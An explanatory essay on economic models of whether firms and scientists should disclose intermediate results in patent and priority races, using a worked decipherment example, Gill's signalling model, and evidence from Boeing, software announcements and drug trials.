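# Disclosing Partial Results in Patent and Research Races

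## Races for patents and priority, and what early disclosure gives away

A research race is a contest in which most or all of the reward goes to whoever finishes, files or publishes first. Firms race for patents, which let an inventor exclude others from using an invention for a limited time. Scientists race for priority, the credit for making a discovery first. Long projects in either race yield intermediate results, which are findings that make progress toward the goal without reaching it. A firm or scientist with such a result must decide whether to reveal it before the race ends.

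Disclosing a partial result lets rivals build on it without having funded it (economists call this a spillover), and may tempt others to join the race. Moscarini and Squintani (2007), in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, treat concealment as the normal case for firms, because good news attracts competitors and imitators. Yet firms do sometimes publish half-finished work, and academic scientists often do. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, collect the motives that economists have proposed for firms: to show strength and commitment, enlarge the market, drive out cautious competitors or stop a rival's patent. Scientists have a simpler motive, because publishing brings them recognition.

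### The exponential race

The standard model of a race comes from Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and Lee and Wilde's reformulation under the same title (1980). Bergstrom and colleagues adapted it to scientists. In their notation, racer i has ability hᵢ, which covers talent, staff, equipment and money, and the problem has difficulty d. The racer's success rate, its chance per unit of time of solving the problem, is hᵢ/d. This rate stays constant during the race, so solution times follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that racer i has the answer by time t is 1 − e^(−hᵢt/d).

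When several people race, their success rates add. If H is the total ability of everyone in the race, somebody succeeds at rate H/d, and the expected time to a solution is d/H. Racer i's chance of being first is its share of the total rate, hᵢ/H.

Bergstrom and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary palaeolinguists who compete to decode a sequence of Stone Age symbols from an Australian cave. Alice, a renowned scholar, has ability 10, and Bob, who is in mid-career, has ability 5. The problem has difficulty 5, so Alice's success rate is 2 a year and Bob's is 1. Working alone, Alice would need six months on average and Bob would need a year. If both work on it, the expected time to a solution is 5/15 of a year, or four months, and Alice wins two times in three.

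Racers also pay to enter and give up other earnings. Suppose, as the paper does, that the winner's prize is V = 20, each racer's entry cost is F = 4, and each unit of ability could earn x = 1 a year in ordinary research. Racer i then expects a net gain of V·hᵢ/H − hᵢ·x·d/H − F, which is 6 for Alice and 1 for Bob.

The process is memoryless. If four months pass without an answer, the expected wait from that day is still four months, and Alice's chance of winning is still two-thirds. Someone rolling a die for a six is likewise no closer after ten failures than at the start. The chance of waiting at least a further time t after already waiting s is e^(−H(s+t)/d) divided by e^(−Hs/d), which equals e^(−Ht/d) and does not depend on s.

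That describes a hunt with no known method fairly well, but not a project in which each month's work builds on the last. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that the contest is hardly a race if past work doesn't improve a firm's chances, because no firm can ever pull ahead. The racers also have nothing to disclose partway, since each has either the whole answer or none of it.

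### Stages, and the price of sharing one

Dividing the project into stages changes this. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models a race in which two firms must each complete two equally difficult stages. The first stage yields an intermediate result that has no value in itself but is needed to begin the second. Within a stage, a firm's past effort still doesn't affect its chance of finishing. But a firm that has completed the first stage is ahead of one that hasn't, so the race can now have a leader and a follower.

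The decipherment example can show what a leader gives away by publishing early. Suppose the first stage is compiling a reliable list of the signs and the second is reading them, each with difficulty 2.5, so that either scholar alone would take as long as before. Alice finishes her list first. To win, Bob must complete his own list before she finishes reading the signs, and then finish reading them before she does. He has a one in three chance of doing each, or one in nine overall. If Alice publishes her list, Bob only has to win the second stage, so his chance rises to one in three.

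| From the moment Alice has the sign list | Alice keeps it | Alice publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's chance of winning | 8/9 | 2/3 |
| Bob's chance of winning | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Expected time to the solution | 2 months 20 days | 2 months |
| Alice's expected payoff | 15.6 | 11.7 |
| Bob's expected payoff | 1.1 | 5.8 |

The payoffs leave out the entry cost, which both have already sunk. Publishing lowers Alice's payoff by 3.9 and raises Bob's by 4.7. Because Bob gains more than Alice loses, both would be better off if she sold him the list privately at any price between those figures. Grossman and Shapiro analyse such a sale as a licence, under which a leader shares its intermediate result for a fee, and find that it often raises the two firms' joint profits because the follower doesn't have to repeat finished work. If Alice instead publishes the list openly in a journal, she receives no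 fee from Bob, so some other benefit has to make up the 3.9.

These figures assume each racer's effort is fixed, but real racers can speed up, slow down or leave. Grossman and Shapiro let firms choose their spending and find that the leader always works harder than the follower. The follower may quit, especially when the prize is small or the fixed costs are large. If the follower catches up, both firms work harder than before. A licence that puts the two level therefore starts the most expensive phase of the race, which can wipe out the gain from sharing.

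Other staged models support the same conclusion. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that in a race without chance, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. They added chance in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) and found that the leader makes more effort than its rival and that efforts rise as the gap narrows.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, doubts that followers give up so easily. When Transmeta unveiled a low-power chip in 2000, Intel promised a matching processor by mid-2001. In Doraszelski's model, past research raises a firm's current success rate, so a firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader.

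Laboratory experiments, in which volunteers race for money, have not settled whether leaders work harder than followers. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers, much as the staged models predict. An earlier experiment, published under Harris and Vickers's title *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. So the 3.9 is only a first estimate of Alice's loss. If Bob would quit after falling behind, keeping the list would be worth 17.5 to Alice, and her loss from publishing it would be 5.8. If he would work harder after falling behind, her loss would be less than 3.9, because the lead she gave up was worth less.

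### Two kinds of prize

How a racer can benefit from disclosing results depends on the prize. A patent office compares an application with the prior art, meaning everything already public, and grants a patent only if the invention is new and would not have been obvious to a skilled person. The finish line of a patent race is the advance an invention must make over the prior art. The winner must describe the invention publicly, but in return receives the right to keep others from using it.

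Scientific priority carries no such right. Under the priority rule, whoever publishes a discovery first gets the credit, and anyone may then use it. The sociologist Robert Merton studied the rule and the quarrels over it, and the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David later asked why scientists would want to give their findings away. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), they argued that scientists work to enlarge a common stock of knowledge, whereas technologists work to earn income from knowledge.

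Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) argue in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* that rewarding scientists for effort would invite idleness, because nobody can observe how hard they work. Other scientists can, however, check a published finding. Runners-up usually get nothing, because once the winner has announced a result, outsiders find it hard to tell someone who nearly had it from someone who copied it. Rewarding only the first to publish therefore sets up a race and makes publication the only way to claim the prize. But the researchers note that scientists are reluctant to release partial results, for fear that rivals will use them to reach the more important ones.

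That fear has some basis. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites a 1974 survey in which nearly two-thirds of scientists had lost a race to publish at least once, and a third were moderately to very concerned about losing their current one.

Priority can be a reason to publish a discovery early, even when seeking a patent is a reason to wait. Researchers at Bell Laboratories made the first point-contact transistor in December 1947. As Barba Navaretti and colleagues recount, the company wanted time to understand the device for its patent applications, while the inventors, John Bardeen and William Brattain, had an interest in publishing a paper to secure their priority. Bell Laboratories filed the first application in February 1948 and kept the discovery secret for about seven months, until just before the paper appeared.

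### What a disclosure changes

A disclosure most directly affects what rivals know. With Alice's sign list, Bob can start reading the symbols immediately.

Early disclosure can also change what rivals believe, even when it teaches them no technique. Barba Navaretti and colleagues quote an estimate that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor merely from learning that one was possible. News of a lead can instead discourage a follower by convincing it that the leader will not quit.

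In a patent race, publication also changes the legal standard, because whatever a firm publishes becomes part of the prior art. If a toolmaker publishes the design of a new hinge, a rival who applies for a patent on a slightly improved version must show that the improvement was not obvious.

Finally, disclosure can secure credit for a partial result. A mathematician who publishes one step of a proof keeps the credit for that step, even if someone else finishes the proof.

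A single publication often has several of these effects, and some may not help its author. Publishing her list would earn Alice a reputation for it, but would also triple Bob's chance of reading the symbols first.

### Three separate questions

Whether Alice should publish depends on how Bob will respond, and his response depends on what he expects of her. Economists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the racers' beliefs are consistent with their strategies, and no racer gains by being the only one to change strategy.

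In the undivided decipherment race, Carol, an early-career researcher with ability 4, would lose about 0.8 on average by joining Alice and Bob. She stays out, and neither of them gains by leaving, so this is an equilibrium. But a model can have more than one equilibrium. If Alice and Carol are already racing, Bob would lose slightly by joining, so that is an equilibrium too. Once racers can hide their results, their beliefs about each other also matter. If every laboratory with a good result publishes it, rivals will take silence as a sign that a laboratory has no good result.

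People who call early sharing beneficial may mean that it benefits the discloser, that it shortens the time to a solution, or that it raises social welfare after accounting for research costs. In the two-stage example, publishing the list leaves Alice worse off by 3.9, but it brings the solution forward by twenty days and leaves the two scholars jointly better off by about 0.8, the value of the working time saved. These results assume that sharing doesn't cause either scholar to drop out or to never enter the race.

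Solving a problem faster can also lower welfare. If Alice raced alone in the undivided contest, the solution would take six months on average and yield 11 after all costs, counting the prize of 20 as its full value to society. With Bob in the race, it takes four months and yields 7. His entry costs 4 and saves two months, so it is worthwhile only if society values having the answer two months sooner at more than 4.

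Economists disagree about whether races usually lead to too much research or too little. Grossman and Shapiro, in line with earlier work, find that racers spend too much whenever the winner's prize equals the social benefit. Moscarini and Squintani find that firms with private information about a project's promise can do too little research. A pessimistic firm quits too early because it cannot see its rival's good news, and if society is impatient enough, total research on the project falls too low. This gives society a reason to want disclosure even when it would hurt the firm that has the news.

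Faster work may also be of lower quality. Hill and Stein studied structural biologists, who race to publish the shapes of proteins. Projects near the top of the range of scientific promise attracted more competition than those near the bottom and finished more than two months sooner, but their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Later teams often had to redo the experiments to improve on these structures, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

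## How a leader discloses to show it will not quit

In the two-stage decipherment race, publishing the sign list lowers Alice's expected payoff of 15.6 by 3.9 if Bob stays in, but would raise it to 17.5 if it made him quit. Assuming Bob would carry on if she kept quiet, she gains from publishing when the chance that this makes him quit is above about two-thirds. But Bob has no reason to quit in that example, because he already knows that Alice is still working and the free list improves his own prospects.

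A disclosure is more likely to drive out a follower that was unsure whether the leader would continue and that would itself face high costs to continue. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a race with both features.

### Gill's model

Two firms have already paid to start a project. The first stage gives each firm an intermediate result, which Gill represents as a number between 0 and 1 for how promising it is. The two results are independent, and every value is equally likely. The leader already has its result, x_a, which only it knows. The follower knows that the leader has a result but is still waiting for its own, x_b.

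The leader now decides, at the same time, whether to pay an unrecoverable development cost c for the second stage and whether to disclose its result at a tiny extra cost. The follower sees any disclosure but cannot see whether the leader has paid c. Once the follower has its own result, it also decides whether to pay c.

A disclosure helps the follower only if the follower's own result is worse than the leader's. The follower then closes a share s of the gap. If s is 0.5, a follower with a result of 0.1 moves up to 0.3 after reading about a result of 0.5. The size of this spillover depends on how similar the two lines of research are, what patent or copyright protection the disclosed material has, and how much detail the leader must reveal to be believed.

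A firm that pays for development always gets a product. The product's value is uniformly distributed between the firm's intermediate result x and 1, so its expected value is (1 + x)/2. A firm that develops alone keeps the whole value. If both firms develop, each keeps only a fraction α of its own product's value, and a low α means fierce competition. A firm therefore benefits from having the market to itself, but being first earns nothing in itself, unlike in the exponential race.

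### Why the follower believes a disclosure

Disclosing can be very cheap. *Research Disclosure*, a journal in which companies pay to publish technical findings, charged $120 a page when Gill wrote. But in the model, a leader that intends to quit gains nothing from publishing, so it would not spend even $120. A follower that sees a disclosure can therefore conclude that the leader will stay in the race.

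This argument works for any fee above zero, provided that a firm that is giving up has no other reason to publish. That condition is demanding, because a firm might publish abandoned work to impress customers or support its share price. If either benefit were worth more than the fee, disclosing would no longer show that the firm will continue. Gill also assumes that the leader cannot exaggerate, because it must either disclose its exact result in a verifiable form or disclose nothing. In the model, disclosing commits the leader to development, whereas a real company can issue a press release and cancel the project later.

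Learning that the leader will continue deters the follower. The quality of the leader's result does not add to this effect, because in the model a poor competing product takes away the same fraction of the follower's profit as a brilliant one. Gill acknowledges that the loss would more realistically depend on how close the two products are in quality, but says that the analysis then quickly becomes intractable.

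### The result each firm needs

A firm that is certain its rival will develop expects to keep α(1 + x)/2, so it pays c only if its result is at least 2c/α − 1, the contested bar. A firm that is certain its rival has quit expects to keep (1 + x)/2, so it needs a result of only 2c − 1, the uncontested bar. A firm facing a bar at or below zero develops whatever its result.

A follower that has seen no disclosure is usually unsure whether the leader is developing. If it thinks the leader is developing with probability ρ, it expects to keep a fraction 1 − ρ(1 − α) of its product's value, and its bar is 2c/(1 − ρ(1 − α)) − 1. A disclosure raises ρ to 1, which raises the follower's bar to the contested one. Followers with results between the old bar and the new one would have developed if the leader had disclosed nothing, but they quit after a disclosure unless what they learn from it raises their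 results above the new bar.

### A worked example

Let α = 0.8, c = 0.5 and s = 0.5. The contested bar is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25 and the uncontested bar is zero.

A leader whose own result x_a is below 0.25 can disclose without helping any follower over the contested bar, because a follower that closes half the gap to x_a is still below 0.25. The follower then stays out with probability 0.25, so the leader expects to keep 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.85 of its product's value. Development is worthwhile if 0.85(1 + x_a)/2 is more than 0.5, which requires x_a to be above 0.176. A leader with a worse result quits and has no reason to disclose.

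A leader that discloses a result above 0.25 risks helping a follower reach the 0.25 bar. Disclosure raises the follower's result to halfway between x_b and x_a, which is at least 0.25 if x_b is at least 0.5 − x_a. If the leader stays silent, the follower's bar for x_b is a different value, k. Disclosure keeps out more followers than silence does only if x_a is below 0.5 − k, so the leader should disclose only in that case.

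k depends on what the follower infers from silence, which depends on which leaders stay silent. The solution is k ≈ 0.189. At this value, leaders quit below 0.176, disclose between 0.176 and 0.311, and develop in secret above 0.311. The silent leaders are the 17.6% that have quit and the 68.9% that are developing in secret, so a silent leader is still developing with probability 0.689/0.865, or about 0.80. The follower therefore expects to keep 1 − 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.84 of its product's value, and its bar is 1/0.84 − 1, or about 0.19, which matches k.

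The table gives the consequences for five possible results, leaving out the tiny disclosure fee and the money both firms have already spent.

| Leader's result | Chance the follower stays out after silence | Chance it stays out after disclosure | Leader's profit if it develops silently | Leader's profit if it develops and discloses | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 19% | 25% | −0.031 | −0.024 | Quit |
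| 0.185 | 19% | 25% | −0.004 | 0.004 | Disclose |
| 0.25 | 19% | 25% | 0.024 | 0.031 | Disclose |
| 0.40 | 19% | 10% | 0.087 | 0.074 | Keep secret |
| 0.80 | 19% | 0% | 0.254 | 0.220 | Keep secret |

The leader with a result of 0.185 develops only because it can disclose. If it had to work in secret, it would expect a small loss and would quit.

The gain from disclosure is small here, at most 0.008, or less than 2% of the development cost, because disclosure only raises the follower's chance of staying out from 19% to 25%. The model rules out a better-informed follower taking a larger share of the leader's customers, which could easily eliminate the gain.

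### Why the best results stay secret

Any disclosure shows equally well that the leader will continue, but disclosing a better result helps the follower more. With these numbers, disclosing a result of 0.5 or more lifts every possible follower over the contested bar. If the leader had disclosed nothing, 19% of them would have stayed out.

Larger spillovers shrink the range of results that the leader discloses. For any s, the leader stops disclosing at (0.25 − k(1 − s))/s. If s rises to 0.9, k rises slightly to 0.193, and the leader discloses only between about 0.18 and 0.26. The lower limit doesn't change, because results below it are too poor to help a follower over the bar, however much of the gap the follower closes.

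If s is 0.1, the leader discloses every result that it goes on to develop. Silence then means that the leader has quit, so a follower that sees no disclosure always develops. At s = 0.2 the outcome depends on expectations. In one equilibrium, the follower takes silence to mean that the leader has quit, and the leader discloses everything it develops. In another, the leader hides results above about 0.61, and the follower is less willing to develop when it sees no disclosure. A third equilibrium lies between these, but Gill regards it as unstable. So even an outsider who knew all the costs and spillovers could not always predict whether a leader with a very good result would disclose it.

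### When silence is enough

Gill solves the model for all values of c and α and finds four patterns.

| Development cost and competition | What the leader does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|
| c is at most α/2 | Always develops, never discloses | Always develops |
| c is between α/2 and α, and α is above 0.5 | Quits with a poor result, discloses a middling one, and hides a very good one unless spillovers are small | Needs a better result after a disclosure than after silence |
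| c is above α/2 but no more than 0.5, and α is at most 0.5 | Always develops, never discloses | Treats silence as a sign that the leader is developing, and often quits |
| c is at least α and above 0.5 | Quits with a poor result and otherwise discloses; if α is at most 0.5, it may develop silently instead | Always quits after a disclosure |

When development is cheap and competition is mild, no announcement can deter either firm. If c is 0.3 and α is 0.8, a firm with the worst possible result still expects 0.4 from a shared market, which is more than c, so both firms develop. A disclosure could only help the follower.

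If c stays at 0.3 but competition is fiercer, with α = 0.4, the contested bar rises to 0.5, so half of all followers will quit if they believe that the leader is developing. Even a leader with a result of zero then wants to develop, because it expects a product worth 0.5 and keeps 70% of that on average, or 0.35, which is more than the cost of 0.3. The follower can work this out, so it concludes that the leader is developing whether or not the leader has disclosed anything. Half of all followers therefore quit even if the leader stays silent, and a disclosure would help followers without making them any more pessimistic.

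This conclusion depends on how the follower interprets silence. If s is no more than 0.5 in this example, there are also equilibria in which the leader always discloses, because the follower would take silence to mean that the leader had quit. Gill finds these unconvincing. He argues that a follower that unexpectedly sees no disclosure should suppose that the leader is playing the equilibrium in which leaders develop in silence. This is a reasonable assumption about beliefs, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

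Fiercer competition can thus make the leader less likely to quit. At a cost of 0.5, the leader quits 18% of the time when α is 0.8. When α is 0.5, it never quits, because the follower expects to lose money by developing against it.

Disclosure matters most when development is expensive and the market cannot support two firms. Suppose development costs c = 0.6 and a product in a shared market earns a fraction α = 0.4 of its value. Even a perfect product, worth 1, would then earn only 0.4 in a shared market, so a follower that knows the leader is developing will quit no matter how much it has learned. The leader develops and discloses any result above 0.2. With a result of 0.5, it expects a profit of 0.15 if it discloses, but it would expect to lose 0.21 if it hid the result and the follower took silence to mean that the leader had quit.

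With the same costs there is a second equilibrium, in which the leader never discloses. The follower then thinks a silent leader is developing with probability 0.8, which is high enough to keep the follower out. The leader earns just as much as when it discloses, but society may be worse off. A leader with a result below 0.2 quits in both equilibria. If leaders normally disclose, the follower infers from silence that the leader has quit, and the project is abandoned only when both results are poor, which happens 4% of the time. When leaders are normally silent, the follower stays out even if the leader has quit, so the project is abandoned 20% of the time.

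### The patent version

The 2004 working paper also gives α a legal interpretation. If both firms develop, they may go to court over a single patent, and α is each firm's chance of winning it. Only one firm can win, so α is at most 0.5. This limit rules out the worked example with α = 0.8 and the pattern of disclosing middling results while hiding the best. In the 2004 model, that pattern arises in markets with room for two somewhat different products.

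The published article, *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2008), presents the whole model as a patent contest. According to its abstract, the leader sometimes discloses to signal commitment, but can deter its rival just as well without disclosing when development costs are low. This matches the working paper's results for α of 0.5 or less.

The 2008 article also finds that a patent office can raise welfare by choosing how often to grant a patent that both firms claim. This choice changes the proportion of followers that the leader deters, which affects welfare because much of the second firm's spending duplicates the first's when both develop the same invention.

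The 2004 formulas show how large the effect could be. Suppose c = 0.3. If the office always grants the contested patent to one of the firms, α is 0.5, the contested bar is 0.2, and one follower in five quits. If it grants only 80% of contested patents, α falls to 0.4 and half of all followers quit. If it grants only 60%, all of them quit. Deterring more followers saves development costs, but some of those followers would have made a better version of the invention than the leader's, so the office should not necessarily refuse as many contested patents as it can.

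### Revealing part of an invention

In Gill's model, the leader reveals either its exact result or nothing, but a real firm can often choose how much to reveal. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) studies this choice for a firm that has already invented a cheaper way to make an existing product. Suppose the old method costs 10 a unit and the new one costs 6. The firm could publish enough for anybody to produce at 8 and keep the rest secret.

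Publishing lowers the rival's costs, but it can also convince the rival that it faces a strong competitor. In the markets studied in *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information* (Anton and Yao, 2003), a firm that expects a low-cost competitor produces less, which leaves more of the market to the inventor. A weak firm can't reveal a better method than it has, and Anton and Yao found that it also loses too much by matching a strong firm's larger disclosures. The rival can therefore infer the inventor's true cost from how much the inventor reveals, even though the inventor withholds part of its method.

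Their 2004 model predicts that a firm will patent and fully disclose a small improvement, and that its rival won't copy it. The firm also patents a medium-sized improvement but keeps part of it secret. The rival copies the published part and risks paying damages, which work much like a licence fee. If patent protection is weak, the firm protects a very large improvement mainly by keeping it secret.

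Stronger patents do not necessarily lead to more disclosure. The 2003 paper concerns a new product whose patent a court may strike down. Disclosure can give the rival technical help and make the inventor look strong. Both effects matter only if the patent is struck down, because the rival cannot sell the product while the patent stands. A stronger patent therefore reduces both the cost and the benefit of disclosure, and a firm with a nearly secure patent may still withhold a great deal.

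Like Gill, Anton and Yao conclude that firms hide their best inventions, but they reason differently, which makes it more credible that firms have a general reason to do so. Their work lends less support to Gill's account of deterrence, because their inventor has already finished and wants its rival to produce less, whereas Gill's leader wants its rival to abandon the research.

Partial disclosure can also help an inventor sell an idea. Buyers won't pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but have little reason to pay once they know. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) showed that an inventor can give away part of the idea to prove the value of the rest, which buyers then bid for. This works only if the inventor also puts some of its own money at risk, and an inventor with less money has to give away more of the idea.

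### Disclosure aimed at investors

Well before Gill, economists had explained voluntary disclosure as a way for firms to raise money. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980), in *Innovation and Communication*, considered a firm that knows its research is promising and wants to issue new shares to pay for it. The firm cannot tell investors what it has found without also telling its competitors, but if it says nothing, investors will undervalue the shares.

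Suppose a company will be worth $100 million once it has raised $20 million, but investors who don't know about its results would value it at only $50 million. To raise the money, it would have to sell them 40% of its shares, leaving the original owners with a stake truly worth $60 million. If the company could convince investors of its full value, it would need to sell only 20%, and the owners would keep $80 million. They would accept a disclosure that helped competitors as long as it reduced the company's value by less than $20 million.

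In the fuller model in *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983), firms compete in research and development, and the leader reveals part of its knowledge to obtain cheaper finance. As Anton and Yao describe it, the disclosure draws more firms into the race. In Gill's model, the leader discloses to discourage rivals from competing. A company's publication of an intermediate result therefore doesn't favor either explanation, and a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to find out what the company's rivals did next.

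### Product announcements as evidence

Gill cites product announcements made long before launch as possible examples of deterrence. One example is the Boeing 7E7, the airliner later renamed the 787. Boeing announced the concept in December 2002, with service to begin in 2008. The next month, Boeing (2003) released an image and a development name, and said that the name "signals the company's commitment to develop a new airplane". In June it revealed that the wings and fuselage would be mostly composite materials. Boeing seems to have acted like Gill's leader, which discloses some technical information to show that it is serious.

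Boeing had recently shelved plans for a larger 747 and for a fast airliner called the Sonic Cruiser. According to the Associated Press report *7E7 decision praised by officials* (2003), analysts thought that dropping the 7E7 as well would destroy Boeing's remaining credibility in the commercial jet market. That risk gave competitors a better reason to believe Boeing's announcements than a publication fee would.

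But the same history weakens the example, because Gill's leader never abandons a project it has disclosed, and Boeing had just abandoned two that the industry knew about. Kingsley-Jones, writing for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, described the company as struggling to keep its credibility with customers, so it had reason to stress its commitment even if no competitor was listening. Boeing also had not fully committed to the 7E7. When its board approved the plane for sale in December 2003, the company still expected the formal launch to come the next year, after airlines had placed firm orders (Boeing, 2003).

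Much of the publicity was for buyers and their financiers. In November 2003, Boeing (2003) reported on a two-day meeting where it had shown the interior to representatives of more than 80% of the owners and operators in that part of the market. Leasing companies and financial institutions were more involved than in earlier Boeing projects. In its January release, Boeing had also forecast sales of up to 3,000 aircraft of this size over 20 years, which is more likely to attract a competitor than to discourage one. Airbus, the most obvious rival, went on to build the A350, which competes with the 787. That doesn't refute Gill's model, in which followers with good enough prospects can continue.

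Gill's other evidence comes from software. Bayus and colleagues had collected data on 123 important products announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60% reached the market at least six months after the announcement, and 22% at least a year after. The figures show that firms reveal their plans early, but not whether competitors dropped similar projects. They also don't show how often firms announce a product and then quit, because the delay can be measured only for products that reach the market. If firms often quit after announcing a product, rivals would have little reason to believe an announcement.

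Commentators have suspected some software companies of announcing products early to scare off competitors. Gill quotes marketing researchers who reported that experts saw Netscape's early announcement of publishing software as a pre-emptive move against Microsoft. Microsoft's own competitors complained that it announced programs it had not yet developed. Their complaint suggests that they took such announcements seriously, but it undermines Gill's assumption that a leader discloses only verifiable results. An early announcement can also persuade customers to wait for the product instead of buying one already on sale, without affecting anybody's research.

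Later models allow for empty announcements. In Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), *Vaporware*, an announcement costs nothing and proves nothing, but it can still convey some information about a product's quality because the firm has a reputation to protect. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* considers an established firm that wants to deter a rival from developing the same product when neither is sure that anyone will buy it. If the firm is bad at forecasting demand and would win few extra customers by announcing early, it announces products it may never develop. If it is good at forecasting, it keeps quiet even about products it plans to develop, because its silence makes the rival doubt that there is a market. Silence also deters the follower in Gill's model, but there it does so because the follower fears that the leader is going ahead with the project.

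Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, looked for a pattern across many industries. They identified 1,797 press releases from 2015 to 2021 in which American firms announced that they had applied for a patent. The US patent office normally keeps applications secret for 18 months, so these firms gave up some secrecy. Unlike Gill's leader, they could reveal that an invention existed without explaining how it worked.

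Angenendt and Ganglmair's model predicts more announcements in industries where firms respond to a strong competitor by cutting back than in those where they respond by competing harder. The data fit this prediction, though the raw difference is modest. At least one firm made an announcement in 35% of the first group of industries and 30% of the second. Announcements were also less common where firms sold very similar products. Angenendt and Ganglmair treat such firms as working on related research, so that one firm's success would encourage the others to continue.

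We would expect both findings if firms consider their rivals' reactions before announcing. But announcements were also more common in industries with many firms of fewer than five employees, which fits Bhattacharya and Ritter's explanation, since small firms often need outside money. The study measures when firms announce, but not what their rivals do afterward. To detect deterrence, researchers need records of which projects rivals drop and when, so some have turned to drug trials.

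## When news of progress makes a rival try harder

A company must test a new drug on people before selling it, first in small early-phase trials and then in larger ones, so starting an early-phase trial is an intermediate result. In *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024), Yue Zhang used project-level records of clinical trials to study how firms change their research investment after a competitor discloses that it has started an early-phase trial.

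Firms invested less in a therapeutic area after a strong rival disclosed a new trial there, and more after a weak rival did. The size of the change in investment also varied with the firm's own strength and with how relevant the disclosure was to its work.

The fall in competitors' investment after strong rivals' disclosures is better evidence of deterrence than Gill's product announcements, which came with no record of what competitors did next. The evidence is still indirect because companies choose when to disclose. If scientists discovered a new way to treat a disease, a weak firm might start a trial and its competitors might invest more, with neither reacting to the other. That could explain the rise in investment after weak rivals' disclosures but not the fall, which could instead occur if strong companies tend to announce trials in areas that others already plan to leave.

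### Falling behind and drawing level

Zhang based the hypotheses on models of two-stage races, in which a firm's response to a rival's success depends on its own position. In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2021) derives these responses for two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm can change its effort at any time, and doubling its success rate quadruples its running costs. A firm can also prove that it has made the first breakthrough without revealing how. One of Kocourek's examples is Samsung's video of a working folding phone. Because disclosure in this model gives the rival no technical knowledge, it can hurt the leader only by changing what the rival believes.

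Kocourek measures the difficulty of the research as αr/v, where α sets the cost of effort, r is the rate at which firms discount future income and v is the value of the patent. The table gives each firm's success rate when the difficulty is 0.1 and both firms' progress is public, calculated from Kocourek's equations with α and v set to 1.

| The firm's own position | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
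|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When its rival makes a breakthrough, a firm that already has one raises its effort by almost half, because it has lost its lead and either firm could now finish first. A firm without a breakthrough cuts its effort by 29%, because it has fallen behind.

If progress is private, a firm that announces a breakthrough doesn't know how its rival will respond. The news will discourage a rival that is still at the first stage, but that rival will work harder if it later catches up. Announcing also puts the firm at a disadvantage. Its rival now knows its position but never gains by revealing a breakthrough of its own, so the firm has to guess where the rival stands.

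For these reasons, firms in the model announce a breakthrough immediately only if the research is difficult enough to keep the rival behind for a long time. Kocourek puts the threshold at a difficulty of about 0.17. At that level, a firm with no competitors would expect to earn about 26% of the patent's value from starting the project. Below a difficulty of about 0.11, where the lone firm would expect at least 35%, no firm announces a breakthrough. Between the two thresholds, a firm with a breakthrough wants the news out but would prefer its rival to announce first, so it announces only some of the time.

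These thresholds come from numerical solutions, and they change if costs rise with effort in a different way. They matter little for the firms' expected profits, which differ by only about 1% between a race with no announcements and one in which all progress is public.

Kocourek and Kováč (2026), in a newer paper with the same title as Kocourek's earlier one, also set out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure in R&D Races*, study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the leader has moved further ahead. According to Ding's summary of their result in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), firms disclose when the deterrent effect is larger.

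If that is right, the disclosures researchers can observe are a biased sample. Firms that expected their news to make rivals try harder would have kept quiet, so news of progress would generally deter rivals less often than published announcements do. But Zhang found that weak firms' disclosures encouraged competitors, so some firms must either misjudge the response or have another reason to disclose, such as a need for investors.

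### Learning that a problem can be solved

Unlike Kocourek's firms, the firms in Choi's (1991) *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* don't know from the start how hard the research is. When one of them completes an intermediate stage, its rival learns that it is behind and so less likely to win. But the rival also learns that the project may be easier than it had thought, which can encourage it to try harder.

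The decipherment race can show how the two effects compare. Suppose Alice and Bob don't know whether the cave symbols are writing or decoration. If they are decoration, nobody can complete either stage. If they are writing, the race goes as before, and while both scholars are still compiling their sign lists, Bob's chance of winning is 7/27, or 26%. If Alice then proves she has a list without sharing it, his chance falls to 1/9, or 11%.

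But Bob now also knows that the symbols are writing. If he had previously put the chance of that at 50%, his overall chance of winning was half of 26%, or 13%, and Alice's news lowers it to 11%. If he had put it at 27%, his chance of winning was only 7%, and the news raises it to 11%. The two effects cancel out if he had put it at 3/7, or 43%. If he had put it lower than that, learning that he is behind gives him more reason to work on the symbols.

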